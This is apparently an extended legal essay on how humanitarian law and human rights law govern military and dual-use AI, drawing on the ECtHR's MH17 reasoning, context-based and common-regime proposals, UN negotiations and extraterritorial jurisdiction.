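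In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights suggested that states would need to give it a clearer legal basis before it assessed compliance with humanitarian law. It went much further in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, a Grand Chamber judgment of 9 July 2025. The Court observed that it had never described the European Convention on Human Rights as the general law and humanitarian law as the special law. It said that it uses humanitarian law to interpret Convention rights in wartime, and that there is "no circumstance" in which humanitarian law completely displaces those rights. It added that it could not avoid interpreting humanitarian law and would assess compliance with it where its task required.

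The part of the judgment on Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 illustrates the method. On 17 July 2014, a missile fired from separatist-held eastern Ukraine destroyed the airliner and killed all 298 people on board. Russia had supplied the launcher, a Buk-TELAR vehicle with its own radar.

The Court first asked whether humanitarian law allowed the launch, because if it did, the two bodies of law might have conflicted. Article 2 of the Convention permits the state to use lethal force for only a few purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence or making an arrest. Killing enemies in battle is not one of them, and Russia had not derogated.

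The answer depended on how a Buk-TELAR identifies aircraft. It normally works with other vehicles, including a separate target-acquisition radar. On its own, it can recognise only its own side's military aircraft as a "friend" and labels everything else, including airliners, a "foe". The Court accepted that whoever fired most likely believed the target was a military aircraft. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake of that kind breaches the principle of distinction. The Court did not decide this question because nothing showed that the mistake was reasonable. Russia gave no evidence that anyone had taken steps to verify the target, and the Court inferred that nobody had. The launch therefore breached the principles of distinction and precautions and could not count as a lawful act of war.

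With that conflict removed, the judges went back to Article 2, found that none of its permitted purposes applied and held that Russia had violated the right to life. They also found that Russia had separately failed to protect life. It could have closed its own airspace near the border, brought in air traffic controllers, told Ukraine about the launcher or warned airlines, and the Court called such measures the very minimum. Russia had also failed to investigate properly, and the relatives' prolonged suffering amounted to inhuman treatment. The rules on attack have no close counterpart to these last findings.

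The launcher was in effect a crude classifier with two labels, so the Court's reasoning is easy to apply to newer systems. The Court considered both the crew's decision to fire and whether the state should have deployed the launcher in that way at all. A government could face the same objection if it let a model nominate targets, with no other check, when the model could not tell a fighter from a civilian with the same name. Withholding the records would not help the government either, because the Court drew inferences against Russia for doing so.

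### Reading one treaty in the light of another

This method rests on an ordinary rule of treaty interpretation. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers must read a treaty's words in their context and in the light of its purpose. Article 31(3)(c) also requires them to take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". Lawyers call this systemic integration. The idea is that states sign each treaty with other international rules already in place, so they presumably did not mean one treaty to contradict another if some other reading is available.

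When an occupier interns a resident, a judge can therefore read "arbitrary" in the Covenant to exclude internment within the limits of the Fourth Geneva Convention. The Covenant still applies throughout, and the judge can find a breach of it if the review of the internment was a sham.

The rule only requires a judge to take the other law into account, not to follow it. It is also much harder to read that law into a closed list of permitted purposes, like the one in Article 2 of the European Convention, than into a word such as "arbitrary". Lawyers disagree about whether "the parties" means every state that has joined the treaty or only those in the dispute. This matters for any rules in Additional Protocol I that are not also customary law.

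Human rights law can also influence humanitarian law. *The impacts of human rights law on the regulation of armed conflict* (2022), in the International Review of the Red Cross, distinguishes an "interpretation process", in which lawyers read humanitarian law in the light of human rights law, from an "application process", in which human rights law applies in its own right. The Yugoslav tribunal's trial judgment in *Kunarac* is an example of interpretation. The judges borrowed the definition of torture from human rights law but dropped its requirement that a public official take part, since humanitarian law also binds armed groups.

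The article finds the formal tools for relating the two bodies of law inadequate and proposes a test of coherence. Under this test, a lawyer who imports a human rights concept into humanitarian law, or applies a human rights treaty directly, should ask whether the result suits the situation and, if it does not, adjust or displace the unsuitable rule. The lawyer needs substantive reasons and cannot prefer a rule just because it is more specific or more recent. Such reasons are needed, for example, in a civil war, where human rights treaties may bind the government but not the rebels.

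This account is more candid about what judges do than the claim that they merely interpret, but its results are harder to predict. An officer or an engineer has to know the rule before acting, and two competent lawyers can easily disagree about whether a norm is "unsuitable". Because the test allows a judge to displace a whole body of rules, it could also sometimes give the same answer as the priority view, though for different reasons.

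### The model's whole life cycle

Combat is a small part of a model's existence. Before an officer sees its output, people have collected data, trained, bought and tested the model, and connected it to other records. In July 2026 Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta argued in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that human rights law covers these stages whatever the finished system is for. They work for the advocacy groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, and were responding to UN talks on military AI in Geneva that June. Most delegations there affirmed that human rights law applies, but the legal discussion focused mainly on the law-of-war rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Delegates largely treated data as a neutral technical input. The United States and Israel took no active part.

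Joris and colleagues set aside the general dispute over how the two bodies of law relate. They argue that research, procurement, everyday use and data collection all fall within the ordinary scope of human rights law. If a state builds a training set through mass surveillance, or registers people's faces and fingerprints and later draws a target list from them, it interferes with privacy when it collects the data. The collection must pass the test for limiting privacy at that point, and a later decision to use the data in a war cannot make up for a failure to do so.

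Human rights law plainly applies to research and collection at home in peacetime, and a defender of priority can accept that. Its application to procurement is less clear, because it contains no detailed code for buying software. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states developing or acquiring weapons, or means and methods of warfare, must always consider the effect on the right to life. That would cover a dedicated targeting system, but less obviously a general-purpose model that a ministry buys for its paperwork and connects to a targeting platform a year later. Joris and colleagues also cite a 2024 General Assembly resolution that calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but such resolutions do not bind states.

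The term "everyday use" is too broad if it covers everything a military does with a model from day to day. Approving names on a target list is everyday work for a targeting cell, and lawyers disagree about how the two bodies of law interact there. The term is safer when limited to uses such as staff records, translation or budgeting. Data about people abroad also raises a problem of jurisdiction.

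The two views differ most over data that a state collects during a war and for the war, as in the screening of occupied residents (use 2). Under complete displacement, human rights law would no longer bind the administration once the screening had a link to the conflict. The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view in its 2025 judgment, which found that Russia had violated the right to private life through unjustified "filtration", the screening of civilians in occupied Ukraine. The court also held that a general power under humanitarian law is not enough for measures in occupied territory, and that the state's own legal order must contain specific provisions and guidance. On that reasoning, the administration in the invented state could not rely only on its security powers under the Fourth Geneva Convention. It would probably need rules on whom it may scan, what the model may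 do with the scans and when they must be deleted.

### Whether "both apply" decides anything

The view that both bodies of law apply at once does not settle what an officer should do if one permits a strike and the other forbids it.

Applying both laws at once still settles a good deal. Where both forbid the same act, as with the shelling of Kisangani or the launch at MH17, the state has breached both, and the victims can still pursue any human rights remedy. Where only one law has a rule, that rule binds, and the lack of a rule in the other does not count as permission. This second point is incompatible with complete displacement, and it matters most for AI because humanitarian law has so few rules on personal data.

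Humanitarian law sometimes permits what human rights law forbids. In theory, a state can nearly always obey both by not using the permission, since no rule requires an army to kill a sleeping enemy soldier or intern a resident. But if the stricter rule always applied, human rights law would in effect have priority, and armies would have to fight under rules written for the police, which hardly any government would accept. Supporters of concurrent application therefore need another way to resolve these conflicts, such as an interpretation that reconciles the two rules, a derogation, or priority for one rule on that point alone.

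The European Court acknowledged in 2025 that the first of these may fail, because unless the state has derogated, the Convention and humanitarian law may conflict in a way that interpretation cannot resolve. But the judges did not have to resolve such a conflict over killing. Apart from MH17, as Nakashidze points out, they examined only attacks that Ukraine said had breached humanitarian law, and Russia was not there to argue that any of them were lawful. The Court had dealt with a conflict over detention in *Hassan* (2014), but it is still unknown how it would treat a lawful killing in battle. Nakashidze expects a formal derogation would let the Court apply humanitarian law's own test, because Article 15 makes an exception for deaths from "lawful acts of war".

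The size of the gap between the two bodies of law depends on the human rights treaty. The Covenant prohibits "arbitrary" killing, so an officer who approves a lawful target from the model's list can usually comply with both. Article 2 of the European Convention lists the purposes for which a state may use lethal force. If the state has not derogated, the officer's government would have to ask the judges to read an unlisted purpose into that article.

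## The view that the activity decides which rules lead

Besides fighting, soldiers at war run checkpoints, guard prisoners and break up riots, sometimes in the same town on the same day. Supporters of the context-based approach therefore let the activity decide which body of law leads. They judge fighting first by humanitarian law, and policing, detention and administration first by human rights law, and they interpret each body of law in light of the other. For example, an officer approving a strike would start from the rules on targeting, while an officer signing a detention order would start from the right to liberty.

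Chatham House's *Practitioners' Guide to Human Rights Law in Armed Conflict* (2016) gives a detailed version of this approach, dividing military operations into "active hostilities" and "security operations". According to the University of Essex's *Defending rights in conflict*, this distinction is crucial to deciding which body of law is the "primary point of reference".

Duffy's *Trials and Tribulations* describes how a lawyer would use the Guide. The lawyer starts with the facts on the ground and sets aside anything with no link to the conflict, because human rights law alone governs it. Everything else goes under one of the two headings. The leading law is only a starting point, and humanitarian law generally carries more weight the closer an operation is to active hostilities.

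This is a form of concurrent application that also sets the order in which the rules are read. It resembles the narrower version of *lex specialis*, in which one rule gives way to another on a particular point, except that human rights law will often prevail. Duffy favours the approach, but she thinks the Guide's labels bring their own definitional problems and may be unnecessary. She also concedes that some complaints about the vagueness of *lex specialis* apply equally here. In her account, a lawyer has to consider both which law suits the situation and which has a clear rule on the point.

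The Geneva Academy urged a similar method in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of its submission, the Academy distinguished three situations in which people die in war. Attacks that humanitarian law forbids, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, also violate the right to life. If an attack kills civilians but complies with humanitarian law, judges should presume that it is also lawful under the European Convention on Human Rights. When guards use force against detainees, or soldiers are unsure who a person is, policing standards apply.

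The British government argued in the same case that humanitarian law should be the first and often the only source of rules in a war between states. But it accepted that the Convention was most likely to matter where humanitarian law had no rule and in running civilian life in occupied territory, which is a good part of what supporters of the context-based approach want. The Court's statement of general principles did not divide cases by activity.

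### Two standards of force

Necessity and precautions, like proportionality, mean one thing in fighting and another in policing. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013) compares the two meanings of each term, reporting on a meeting of 22 experts that the ICRC held in Geneva in 2012.

| | Fighting | Policing |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The law presumes that force against a fighter is necessary, whether or not he is a threat at that moment. | Officers may use lethal force only as a last resort, to protect life. |
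| Proportionality | Attackers weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The target's life does not count. | Officers weigh the danger a person poses against the harm to that person and to bystanders, and use as little force as they can. |
| Precautions | Planners take constant care to spare civilians. | Planners try to avoid the use of force altogether. |

One case the experts discussed shows how much these standards differ. In a civil war, the army finds a fighter from an armed group asleep at home with his family, in territory the government controls. The rules on fighting allow the army to attack him if it takes precautions and does not expect excessive harm to his family. The rules on policing require it to try to arrest him, and soldiers may shoot him only if he threatens somebody's life.

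The standards also differ on when an investigation is required. Human rights bodies expect an effective investigation at least whenever someone alleges a violation of the right to life. Humanitarian law requires one mainly for suspected war crimes and for some deaths of prisoners.

The ICRC takes a middle position. It accepts that an army may kill a fighter at any time, unless soldiers could clearly capture him at no extra risk to themselves. Some of the experts denied that humanitarian law contains any such limit.

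Policing rules are in some respects less restrictive than the rules for hostilities. Police forces use tear gas and expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body, but the law explicitly forbids armies to use either in hostilities. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2016) defends this difference partly on the ground that the same weapon raises different issues in the two settings. This is a precedent for judging one tool by two sets of rules, depending on what people are doing with it.

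### The factors that sort a situation

The experts were divided over the sleeping fighter. A small majority chose the rules on fighting, mainly because humanitarian law lets armies attack fighters for being fighters, whatever they are doing. Some argued that requiring soldiers to capture him would give him the same protection as a civilian. The minority gave more weight to the fact that he was asleep, away from other fighters and in an area the government controlled, which made an arrest feasible. The two groups were closer in practice, because most experts in the majority thought a reasonable commander would probably order a capture anyway, to gain intelligence and keep local support.

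The ICRC says that lethal force in non-international conflicts needs an analysis specific to the facts. Lawyers have proposed several factors for that analysis, and the experts did not think equally well of them:

- The person's status, function or conduct. Many of the experts considered this the main legal test, if not the only one. The rules on fighting cover force against enemy soldiers, members of armed groups and civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities. Policing rules cover force against everyone else.
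- Control of the area and of the operation. The more control soldiers have, the easier an arrest should be. At a separate ICRC meeting on occupation, two experts proposed this as a test and all but one of the others received it well. The experts in 2012 were more sceptical, because soldiers may control a house but not the village around it.
- The intensity of the violence. Heavy fighting counts in favour of the rules on fighting. Most of the experts did not think this decisive, although some found it useful as background.
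- Distance from the battlefield. The vast majority rejected this factor, partly because it would encourage fighters to operate from outside the conflict zone.
- Whether soldiers or police are acting. Most rejected this too, since police sometimes fight and soldiers often do police work.

The time available mostly affects what a standard requires in practice. Under policing rules, for example, officers must try warnings and lesser force first unless that appears impossible.

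Sometimes both standards apply in the same place. The experts largely agreed that if fighters hide in a rioting crowd and shoot at soldiers, the rules on fighting cover force against the fighters and policing rules cover force against the rioters. Several doubted that soldiers could tell fighters from rioters, and thought it more practical to follow a step-by-step procedure for the whole crowd, beginning with warnings.

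### Who does the sorting

Armed forces have to decide much of this before an operation. Colombia's use two sets of rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force. A "blue card" covers law enforcement and a "red card" covers combat, and the battalion commander decides which one applies. The commander may choose the blue card even against an enemy force, if it is very weak. An officer told the meeting that soldiers find the system easy to understand, though some complain that they have to do police work under the blue card. As Gaggioli notes, the system is built on the assumption that only one standard applies at a time, so it may not suit a riot with fighters in the crowd.

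Human rights law also requires planners to provide suitable training and equipment if they expect soldiers to police a crowd. Some of the experts applied this duty whenever planners could reasonably have foreseen civilian unrest, whether or not they wanted their troops to deal with it.

Soldiers on the ground then have to notice when the facts no longer match their orders. Investigators and judges classify the situation again afterwards, with more time and usually more information. One expert thought control and intensity were most useful at this stage, for deciding whether a death called for a criminal investigation.

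### The four uses

In the invented state, ranking suspected fighters (use 1) falls under active hostilities. That state is at war with another state, and even some of those who wanted policing rules for the sleeping fighter accepted status as a sound test in that kind of war. But the model is estimating whether a person is a fighter, and that fact determines which standard applies. If the army treats a man as a fighter because the model put him near the top of a list, it also lets the model's guess determine which rules protect him. Humanitarian law guards against this by presuming that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. The officer therefore has to establish the person's status from evidence before relying on the more permissive standard.

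Screening residents of the occupied town (use 2) looks more like a security operation. The 2012 meeting did not cover detention, but Duffy observes that an occupying army's work may involve no clashes and may be closer to the situations for which states wrote human rights law. This suggests that human rights law leads for the face scans, on which the Geneva Conventions have no rule. Internment is less clear, because the Fourth Geneva Convention has precise rules on it. The setting still suggests that human rights law leads, but a lawyer following Duffy would give those rules considerable weight.

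The police at home (use 3) start from human rights law because of the work they are doing. If the army asked them to help attack enemy commandos behind the lines, the rules on fighting would lead for that operation, even though they are police.

The hospital (use 4) fits neither of the Guide's headings, which are for military operations. Human rights law still covers ordinary patients, and the humanitarian rules on medical care, rather than those on attack, protect wounded enemy soldiers there. A split between fighting and policing leaves out these medical rules.

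### Cases that change or overlap

Suppose soldiers in the occupied town go to arrest a man whom the model has flagged as a security threat, and people in his house open fire. Both policing rules and the rules on fighting allow the soldiers to shoot back, because their attackers are threatening life. Policing rules do not allow them to attack enemy soldiers in the house who are not shooting, but the rules on fighting do, unless those enemy soldiers surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

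A court can fault a state for planning a raid poorly even when the raid turns into a gun battle. In *Hamiyet Kaplan* (2005), which Gaggioli describes, Turkish forces killed armed members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, in such a raid. The European Court of Human Rights faulted the preparation and the investigation, but not the shooting itself. The forces had no non-lethal weapons and no training in non-lethal arrest. Turkey did not recognise that it was in an armed conflict, which may have affected the Court's reasoning, so the case is an uncertain guide to how courts would treat an acknowledged war. Still, a state that plans an arrest because an AI model flagged someone should expect judges to ask how it checked the flag and what it told the soldiers about the risk of error.

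Police and targeting staff who share a database may look up the same record within minutes of each other. The experts' answer to the riot suggests classifying each search by its purpose, so that a search for suspects to arrest counts as policing and a search for targets counts as part of the fighting, while the database itself is classified as neither. But this works only if the records separate grounds for arrest from grounds for attack. Police can usually arrest someone on reasonable suspicion of an offence, whereas an army may attack a civilian only while that person is taking a direct part in hostilities.

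NATO commanders faced this distinction in Afghanistan, where some initially wanted to treat drug lords as direct participants in hostilities because they financed the Taliban. Many troop-contributing countries disagreed, and operations against drug lords became law enforcement. A record that says only "finances the Taliban" might therefore support an arrest but not make the person a lawful target. If a language model shortens the entry to "Taliban-linked", an officer reading the summary can't tell whether the person financed the Taliban or fought for it.

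Software may also produce an answer before anyone has classified the situation. For example, a camera at a checkpoint might match a driver's face to a list of fighters while the car is still moving and the soldiers have not yet decided whether they are policing a road or facing an attack. The experts discussed a similar case without the camera, in which a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores an order to stop. They broadly agreed that soldiers in doubt must escalate in steps, starting with warnings and using lethal force only as a last resort.

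They disagreed on the reason. Many derived the steps from humanitarian law's duty to verify targets and its presumption that an unidentified person is a civilian. Others derived them from policing law, arguing that the rules on fighting do not allow soldiers to use any force against a person whose status is in doubt. On that reading, policing law is more permissive, because it allows some force to make a car stop. Either way, soldiers have a default that does not require them to classify the situation within a second. A face match gives them a reason to stop the driver and check who he is, but either the list or the match may be wrong.

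### What a designer can settle in advance

One expert at the 2012 meeting objected that factors such as control and intensity suit judges, who apply them after the fact, better than soldiers, who need clear and simple rules for split-second decisions. The objection is stronger for a designer. A soldier can at least see what is happening, but an engineer who builds a system a year before the war cannot know who will control the town or how heavy the fighting will be, and cannot simply write "it depends on the context" into a specification.

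Supporters of the approach can reply that the designer does not have to classify every future situation. As with the Colombian cards, an agency can prepare a separate deployment for each kind of operation, with its own instructions, access and data, and make a named commander responsible for choosing between them.

A deployment for arrests might show the evidence for suspecting someone and the chance of mistaken identity, and refuse to rank people by military value. It would hold no targeting intelligence, and only staff with powers of arrest would have access. A deployment for targeting would need separate evidence of each person's status and information about civilians nearby. Both would record who asked for what, so that investigators could work out which standard applied.

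This answers much of the objection, but a general-purpose model is harder to confine than a card. An officer using the arrest system can type a question about targets in ordinary language, and the model may well answer it despite its instructions. Limits on data are more reliable, since a model cannot look up coordinates in a database it isn't connected to. Separate deployments also help little when an arrest turns into a battle, unless someone on duty has the authority to switch systems and knows when to do it. Setting the data limits and assigning that authority fall mainly to the agency that runs the system. The company that trained the model may not know what kind of operation is under way.

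## The view that AI needs one set of rules for military and civilian use

A company that cannot tell whether its model is helping with an arrest or an attack would find the law easier to follow if the same rules covered both. Some lawyers therefore want states to adopt at least some rules for AI itself that would bind armies, police forces and hospitals alike. For example, if a treaty banned AI for mass surveillance everywhere, an official could know that such a system was unlawful without first working out whether there was a war or what kind of operation was under way.

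Viveros Álvarez made a detailed case for this view in *Piercing the Veil* (2026). She is an international lawyer who served on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI.

### The case that the separation has failed

Viveros Álvarez agrees with most other lawyers that existing international law is neutral about technology and already applies to AI. But she doubts that anyone can stretch it to cover every new capability, and she argues that separate military and civilian regimes depend on a boundary that no longer exists in practice.

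In her account, governments and companies have done as much as the technology to remove the boundary. China has pursued "military-civil fusion" since at least 2014. In 2024 Germany's research ministry proposed revising the policy that keeps universities out of military research. Google, Meta and OpenAI have lifted restrictions on military use of their systems. In June 2025 the US military made executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels. Starlink, which normally provides internet access to civilians, has also carried Ukrainian military communications, and US forces reportedly used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela.

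Viveros Álvarez also thinks AI differs from earlier disruptive technologies because industry leads its development, whereas governments kept control of the others. This overstates the difference, since dye manufacturers made much of the poison gas of the First World War. But anyone can copy an open-source model across a border in seconds, which was impossible with a gas plant.

Most rule-makers have nevertheless kept the two domains apart. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide to AI governance mentions "dual-use applications" without defining them. Viveros Álvarez warns that such gaps allow "forum shopping", in which developers choose whichever regime has the weakest requirements. A company might develop a face-matching product as a defence system, exempt from civilian rules, and later offer it to police.

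Her examples show that the same companies, people and models now serve both military and civilian purposes, but not that the uses have merged. An officer approving a strike is still doing something different from a doctor sorting patients. The evidence therefore supports common rules on how companies build and test models better than common rules on what people may do with them.

### Prohibitions everywhere and graded duties for the rest

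Viveros Álvarez proposes two tiers of binding rules for all AI systems, civilian and military. The first consists of "red lines", or absolute bans, on:

- fully autonomous weapons, and decision-support systems with no human oversight
- generative AI in any safety-critical system
- AI in the development, authorisation or use of weapons of mass destruction
- models that seek power, deceive people, carry out cyberattacks on their own or recursively improve themselves
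- AI for mass surveillance.

Systems with lesser risks would fall into the second tier, where duties would increase with risk. She mentions technical safeguards and ethical guardrails for this tier but does not list specific duties. An independent global body would define the rules for both tiers, check that states and companies follow them, and enforce them.

In the invented state, the ban on mass surveillance would probably stop the military administration from scanning everyone in the occupied town (use 2), without anyone first having to settle how the two bodies of law interact. The result for the army's target list (use 1) depends on what counts as oversight. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name is a human in the process, and states would have to specify in a treaty whether that is enough. Read literally, the ban on generative AI in safety-critical systems would also stop the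 hospital from sorting patients with a language model (use 4), because mistakes in triage can kill. States would need a narrower definition if they wanted to keep such tools.

The ban on models that deceive or seek power applies to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, and none of the other three views offers such a rule. The second tier is less distinctive, because a regulator deciding how strict a duty should be would have to ask what a system is for and whom it could harm, much as supporters of the context-based approach already do.

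Joris and colleagues favour a milder version. They would build military rules on principles that states have already accepted for AI in general, such as transparency, accountability and oversight, and add special rules only where the military domain requires them. They credit a similar suggestion to Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). This version needs no global enforcement body and starts from texts that many governments have already approved.

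### Two other places to attach a rule

In *The LLM Mirage*, a paper on US security policy, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose basing AI rules on harmful effects. US policy has often sorted AI by the computing power that goes into it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Gupta and Reddie object that small systems can be just as dangerous in war as large ones. Ukrainian forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware.

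Their definition of AI weaponization covers deliberately using a system to harm people physically or psychologically, damage computer systems, or gain a lopsided advantage in a conflict. It also covers giving substantial help with any of these, and a system's "objective immediate capability" to do them. They draw on humanitarian law, in which a commercial product can become a weapon through the way people use it. But their definition goes beyond intended military effects, because capability alone is enough, whatever the developer intended.

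Gupta and Reddie do not count a crop-monitoring model as weaponized if it would need substantial retraining to find military targets. A general-purpose model is a harder case, because an analyst may only have to type a different request. A hospital's copy would then have the same immediate capability as an army's. Gupta and Reddie say their definition can leave out a large model in benign use if there is no credible scenario for misuse, but that exception is difficult to apply when an army is already running the same model on target lists.

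The proposed tests would measure what a system can do, such as recognise targets in poor conditions or write working code to exploit a software flaw, and the US government would adjust its export controls to match. The proposal excludes broader civilian harms, so a police system that keeps confusing two suspects could pass all of the tests.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, want separate, technically specific rules for military AI. They would require extra oversight if a military system meets two conditions:

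1. It depends on machine learning that brings risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. It contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises and a person oversees it.

They call such systems AI-powered lethal autonomous weapons. The second condition covers more than that name suggests, and their examples include Maven and Lavender. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, doesn't qualify because it behaves predictably.

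They argue for technical detail because of how models fail. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. A system tested only in temperate parts of Europe may do badly in the tropics even if its training data covered them, and its operators may not notice. A general requirement for human oversight does little to help if the overseer cannot tell that the model has become unreliable.

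Simmons-Edler and colleagues agree with Viveros Álvarez that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, but draw almost the opposite conclusion. They fear that governments will respond by restricting publication, travel and international collaboration in civilian research, and they want distinct rules for AI weapons partly to prevent that. Of the invented state's four uses, only the target list would meet both conditions. But the failures the researchers describe can also occur outside weapons. A triage model tested in one city's hospitals may do badly in another city's, so a duty to test a model in the conditions where people will use it would make sense for all four uses.

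### What states have done at the UN

In resolution 79/239 of 2024, the General Assembly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views from governments and others. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the report that followed in 2025 was the first by a Secretary-General on the subject.

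The Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, arranging three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The mandate reproduced by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to "share perspectives" on the report, on proposed norms and on next steps. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had voted on the text in November, with 166 states in favour and five against. The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had supported the previous year's resolution but objected that the new one risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology".

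The United States did not attend the Geneva meeting of 15–17 June 2026. Joris and colleagues report that Israel and most of the big technology companies in the field did not actively participate either. Delegates therefore heard little from some of the main users and makers of the systems they were discussing. The organisers set aside only one hour for existing and proposed norms.

Participants considered ideas ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia adamantly opposed anything binding, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). China supported the idea, but Russia was willing to talk only in a forum that worked by consensus.

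In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, to study new military technologies. In a February 2025 draft, summarised in Raja's *HRC's “think tank” holds its 33rd session from 17 to 21 February* (2025), the committee warned that technologies developed for armies may also end up in civilian settings, which complicates states' legal duties. It called for safeguards from development to disposal. It also found no international standards specifying what existing human rights law requires of states and others when they develop or use these technologies. The committee decided to send the finished study to the Council's session that autumn (UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee, *Report of the Advisory Committee on its thirty-third session*, 2025).

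In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, following recommendations from the advisory body on which Viveros Álvarez had served. Their mandates cover only the non-military domain. The panel may therefore study a language model used in a hospital but has no mandate to study the same model in a targeting system.

The Assembly's committees continued to treat military and civilian AI separately in the autumn of 2026. On 30 October the First Committee approved a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, according to Nguyen's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). In late November the Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a text on non-military AI that the United States and the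 European Union had opposed. The count was 79 in favour and 57 against, while 47 states abstained (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia had proposed the text, which supports the scientific panel and the global dialogue (РАПСИ, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026). Neither vote moves towards a common set of rules, and the military resolution drew far more support than the civilian text.

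Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons also ended in November. States committed to developing regulations by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), but opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers left open whether the rules would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

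### Whether a common regime would improve on existing law

Both bodies of law already apply whatever tool a state uses, so a sceptic can accept most of Viveros Álvarez's facts and still ask what a new regime would add. Viveros Álvarez replies that interpretation alone cannot close every gap. The Advisory Committee's draft gives her some support, since an engineer can make little use of a rule that applies to AI if nobody has explained what it requires. But detailed guidance could fix that without a new treaty. Her case is stronger on enforcement, because guidance cannot create an institution with the power to inspect models and act on what it finds.

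States have already built one regime roughly like this, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It applies in peace and in war, and its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites. However, its rules still depend largely on purpose, so a state may hold a toxic chemical for industry or medicine but not as a weapon. Inspectors can measure a stock of chemicals, but a copy of an AI model fits on a drive and looks the same whatever task it performs.

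A common rule could also weaken the stricter of two existing standards. Suppose states agree that a person must review every important output, and armies insist on a review that a targeting officer can finish in a minute. Police forces could then argue that a minute is enough before an arrest. Some civilian rules would also be unworkable in war. For example, armies could not give enemy fighters on a target list a patient's right to see and correct the data behind a decision. States would probably add military exceptions until the treaty contained two sets of rules again.

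Viveros Álvarez answers that her proposal would neither militarise civilian AI nor "civilianize" military operations, and that the protections of humanitarian law and human rights law are cumulative. Drafters could preserve both sets of protections with a saving clause like Article 5 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids states to use the Covenant as a pretext for reducing rights they recognise elsewhere. Such a clause works well with absolute bans, since a ban on mass surveillance, for example, does not reduce anyone's existing protection. It is less reliable for graded duties, because courts and regulators may come to treat the common duty as sufficient.

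The hardest problem is political. The United States objected to a resolution that only arranged three days of talks, so it is very unlikely to accept a global body with powers of enforcement. Many states are reluctant to sign even non-binding texts. *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War* (Ermert, 2026) reports that only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations at a 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might bring the United States and Russia into a new process, since either could block what it disliked. But Viveros Álvarez points out that states have already used consensus as a veto in the talks on autonomous weapons.

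Supporters can reply that a process is universal if every state may join, even if some choose not to, and that absent states can join later. A treaty without the United States would not bind the US military, which runs Maven, but it could bind US allies. Meanwhile, UNIDIR has a new AI centre with funding from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, and is drafting voluntary guidelines for companies, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). A government that wanted common rules could also start with its own purchasing, by requiring the same basic tests of a model whether its army or its health service was buying it.

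## Whether human rights law reaches people affected abroad

Common rules for AI are some way off, so for now a person abroad whom a model selects for attack must rely on humanitarian law and any human rights treaties the attacking state has joined. Those treaties protect only people within the state's jurisdiction, so lawyers must decide whether the person falls within it before they can weigh the two bodies of law against each other. A person outside it has no claim under the treaties, even if human rights law continues to apply in full during war, and may be protected only by humanitarian law.

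Jurisdiction is different from attribution, which concerns whether an act was the state's own. Bombing by a state's air force is plainly the state's own act, but states disagree about whether it creates duties under a human rights treaty towards the people below.

### Control of territory, a person or a right

A state that effectively controls an area abroad owes everyone there the full range of treaty rights. The European Court of Human Rights developed this test in cases about Turkey's occupation of northern Cyprus, and in 2025 applied it to the parts of Ukraine that separatists or the Russian army held. The invented state's military administration would also meet the test, so the residents it scans (use 2) would have a right to privacy wherever the servers are.

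A state can also have jurisdiction over a person without controlling the surrounding area, most clearly when it holds that person in custody. The European Court of Human Rights has also found jurisdiction in some isolated killings at close range, including the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London (*Carter v. Russia*, 2021). When jurisdiction rests on control over a person, the state owes only the rights relevant to that person's situation. For example, a state holding a prisoner abroad must not torture them, but it does not have to run the local schools.

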